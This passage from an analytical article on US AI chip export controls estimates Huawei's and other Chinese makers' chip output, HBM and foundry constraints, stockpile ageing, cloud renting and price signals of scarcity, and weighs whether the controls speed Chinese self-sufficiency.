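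The other Chinese makers are much smaller. In the same half-year Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of a market of 2 million chips, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Cambricon's share was about 100,000 chips. Its reported target for the whole year is 500,000, which Tom's Hardware notes depends on how much capacity SMIC gives it and whether it can find HBM.

Forecasts for the whole Chinese industry conflict. TrendForce expects shipments of 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026, according to Global Times. IDC expects the whole market, including Nvidia, to grow 19 percent from about 4 million, to fewer than 5 million. The two firms must be counting different products. Estimates of Nvidia's share differ even more. IDC put it at 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while the investment bank Bernstein forecast 8 percent for the year. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief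 executive, said in May that it was zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

### What each chip can do

Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations a second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. On 4-bit numbers, which companies increasingly use to run AI models, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027 and Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

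Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. But Nvidia's 72 chips can all exchange data at full speed at once, while data between distant Huawei chips has to share links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference (running finished models).

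### Memory runs out before foundry capacity

SMIC can probably make enough processor dies for Huawei. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would give Huawei millions of dies. But JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor made by SMIC takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three for a similar chip at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

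Huawei has already adapted its design to SMIC's yields. Many of the dies in its 2025 flagship, the 910C, came from TSMC through Sophgo and measured about 665 square millimetres. The 950 uses dies of about 400 square millimetres, which are less likely to contain a defect.

HBM is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory it could find:

| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
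|---|---|
| Low-power DRAM, which CXMT could supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stock | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese firms built up their stock of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, before the new controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates the stock at about 13 million stacks and assumes that Huawei got 80 percent. Epoch expects it to run out during 2026, about two years after the controls. Huawei's 2025 output, much of it built from Korean memory and Taiwanese dies, therefore reflects the company's stockpile more than China's production capacity. Huawei's strong sales in 2019, after its listing, were misleading for the same reason.

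The smuggling figures are much weaker evidence. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products and calls the result "highly speculative". Huawei may also have sources of HBM that nobody has counted. It has not named the maker of its HBM (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*).

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects that the chips it could build in 2028 would equal just under 1 million H100s, barely more than its whole output in 2026. Chips with low-power DRAM would add to that. Nvidia would by then be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s a year. The reason for the gap changes in the meantime:

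2026: 73 times as much usable HBM × 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times as much usable HBM × 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte ≈ 100

China can close the first part of the gap by building memory plants, and CXMT is expanding quickly. The second part depends on processors, where SMIC's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines holds Huawei back. Smuggling would not close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

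### Why a stock of chips ages

A plant can use a lithography machine for decades, and a diode from 2024 does the same job in a 2026 car. AI chips also keep working for years, but each new generation makes the older ones a smaller share of the world's computing power. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes fast growth in the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also sells more chips every year.

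A stock of chips quickly loses relative value as production grows. If Beijing let in all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong tomorrow, mainland China would gain the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by Epoch AI's measure. That is about 2.6% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, and about 0.6% of the nearly 100 million it expects in 2028.

600,000 ÷ 23 million = 2.6% of Nvidia's output in 2026

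600,000 ÷ 100 million = 0.6% of Nvidia's output in 2028

Even if no chips failed, the stock would be worth less than a quarter as much by this measure after two years. These figures imply that Nvidia's output roughly doubles every year, so to keep pace a firm has to add about twice as much computing power each year as it did the year before.

The same growth shortens the time that a stock of uninstalled chips protects a firm. If a firm stores 24 months' supply at today's rate of use, and that rate doubles each year, the stock runs out after about 15 months. A 12-month supply runs out after about nine. Doubling the stock therefore adds about six months of protection, instead of the twelve suggested by the earlier example, which assumed constant needs.

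Stockpiled parts can also become outdated. Most of the foreign HBM that Huawei had left from 2024 was an older type that does not fit the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in the 910C, the previous year's chip.

Ageing chips matter less to a firm that doesn't need to match the leaders. Running an existing model takes the same number of calculations next year as this year, and an older chip does that job as well as it ever did. Prices in China reflect this. One person told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland by the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. The H200 had become scarcer in China over that year.

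### Using chips without owning them

Renting avoids the problem of ageing chips, because a customer can move to newer ones when the data centre installs them. Renting also makes figures for chips shipped to China a poor measure of the computing power Chinese companies use. The H200 licences required most of each company's allowance to stay abroad, where the company could still use the chips over a network.

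*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the chip controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from getting the same computing power from the cloud. The paper finds that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule on remote access only partly addresses the cloud problem.

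A company that rents computing power loses it on the day the data centre ends the contract, whereas Huawei could draw on its stored processors for months after TSMC stopped deliveries. If data centres comply, the remote-access rule could therefore hurt Chinese companies sooner than most listings have hurt their targets. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

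The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. The patterns do not show where the chips were. A developer could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in Malaysia.

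### Signs of scarcity in China

Prices are the best evidence that computing power is short in China. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for its 950DT chip, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The price of the 950PR, a version with slower memory, rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Even the older 910C went up from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000. Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent before launching it.

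Some of this comes from the worldwide HBM shortage, which would have raised prices without any controls. But Reuters' sources in The Standard said Chinese chipmakers buy HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. The worldwide shortage can't explain that price gap, so the gap is the best available sign of what the controls add to prices.

The higher prices also widen Nvidia's advantage in computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000, which gave a $40,000 B300 about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At Huawei's quoted price, the B300 offers more than six times as much. But a buyer in China cannot get a B300 for $40,000. In October, an H200 cost about 750,000 yuan there, including its share of the server. Two 950DTs match its calculating speed for about 500,000 yuan, not including a server. Nvidia's chips are so scarce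 in China that Huawei's can compete with them on price.

Huawei also acknowledged at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX doubled this year's shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 and gave ByteDance chips that Iluvatar had meant to use itself, one of Reuters' sources said. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, Inc. Russia reports. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

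Chinese AI models are not necessarily as far behind as Chinese chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and that Chinese developers responded with better software and models that need less computing power. The best-known developers also trained on Nvidia chips, so their models reflect access to those chips through smuggling, renting and older purchases as much as the quality of the Ascend. The gap between Chinese and American models is therefore a poor test of the controls. A small gap could mean that the controls had failed, or that efficient methods had made up for a real shortage of chips.

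### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang argued for years that the controls forced Nvidia to cede a $50 billion market to Huawei. The sales figures fit his argument. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent in the year to the first half of 2026, while nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks grew. UBS expects Chinese firms to hold 83 percent of their home market in 2027 and 88 percent in 2028, up from about 40 percent in 2025, according to HK01's *瑞銀看高本土算力生態 料2028年國產AI晶片市佔88% 出貨增六倍* (2026).

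A firm can gain market share just because its rival has left, so these figures alone do not show better technology. Epoch AI describes how a rival's exit could also help a firm improve its products. When Chinese AI companies have to use Ascend chips, they find faults in Huawei's software, as American companies did in Nvidia's, and Huawei can then fix them. Epoch AI thinks this has only begun, and that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia when they can.

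Unlike many earlier measures, the AI chip controls also restrict the inputs needed to make substitutes. In 2007, a Chinese firm that could not buy an American component could often try to make one with whatever machines it could import. Huawei can have many willing customers and still lack HBM and fine lithography. The demand the controls create is therefore likely to speed up software and chip design more than manufacturing.

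Much of the push towards Chinese chips also began before the controls. Beijing set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in October 2018, seven months before BIS listed it. When Washington allowed H200 sales again, Beijing kept most of the chips out. This could plausibly reflect either its earlier push for Chinese chips or a distrust of American supply caused by years of controls. The controls probably made more difference to private buyers than to the government. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were still ordering American chips in 2026, and there is little sign that they would have moved to Ascend in large numbers by choice.

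Supporters of the controls reply that a delay matters more in AI than in most industries. The Hudson Institute argues that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, because a company with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments. Perry World House calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the best available computing power grows. If it doubles every year, a firm three years behind has an eighth of what the leaders have. If it grows by a quarter each year, the same firm has about half.

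That argument is strongest for training the largest models over the next few years. It is weaker for running models, which older chips and Chinese ones can do, and weaker still if Chinese companies can rent or smuggle the chips they are not allowed to buy. It also becomes less certain after 2030, because Huawei plans to start stacking two layers of circuits in its Ascend chips that year, which would pack in more transistors without finer lithography. Most of the bonding machines it needs are outside the export controls, according to Epoch AI, although Nvidia is likely to stack denser circuits about two years earlier. The case for delay therefore depends on a forecast that the most important advances in AI will come before about 2030, and past export controls provide no evidence on that.
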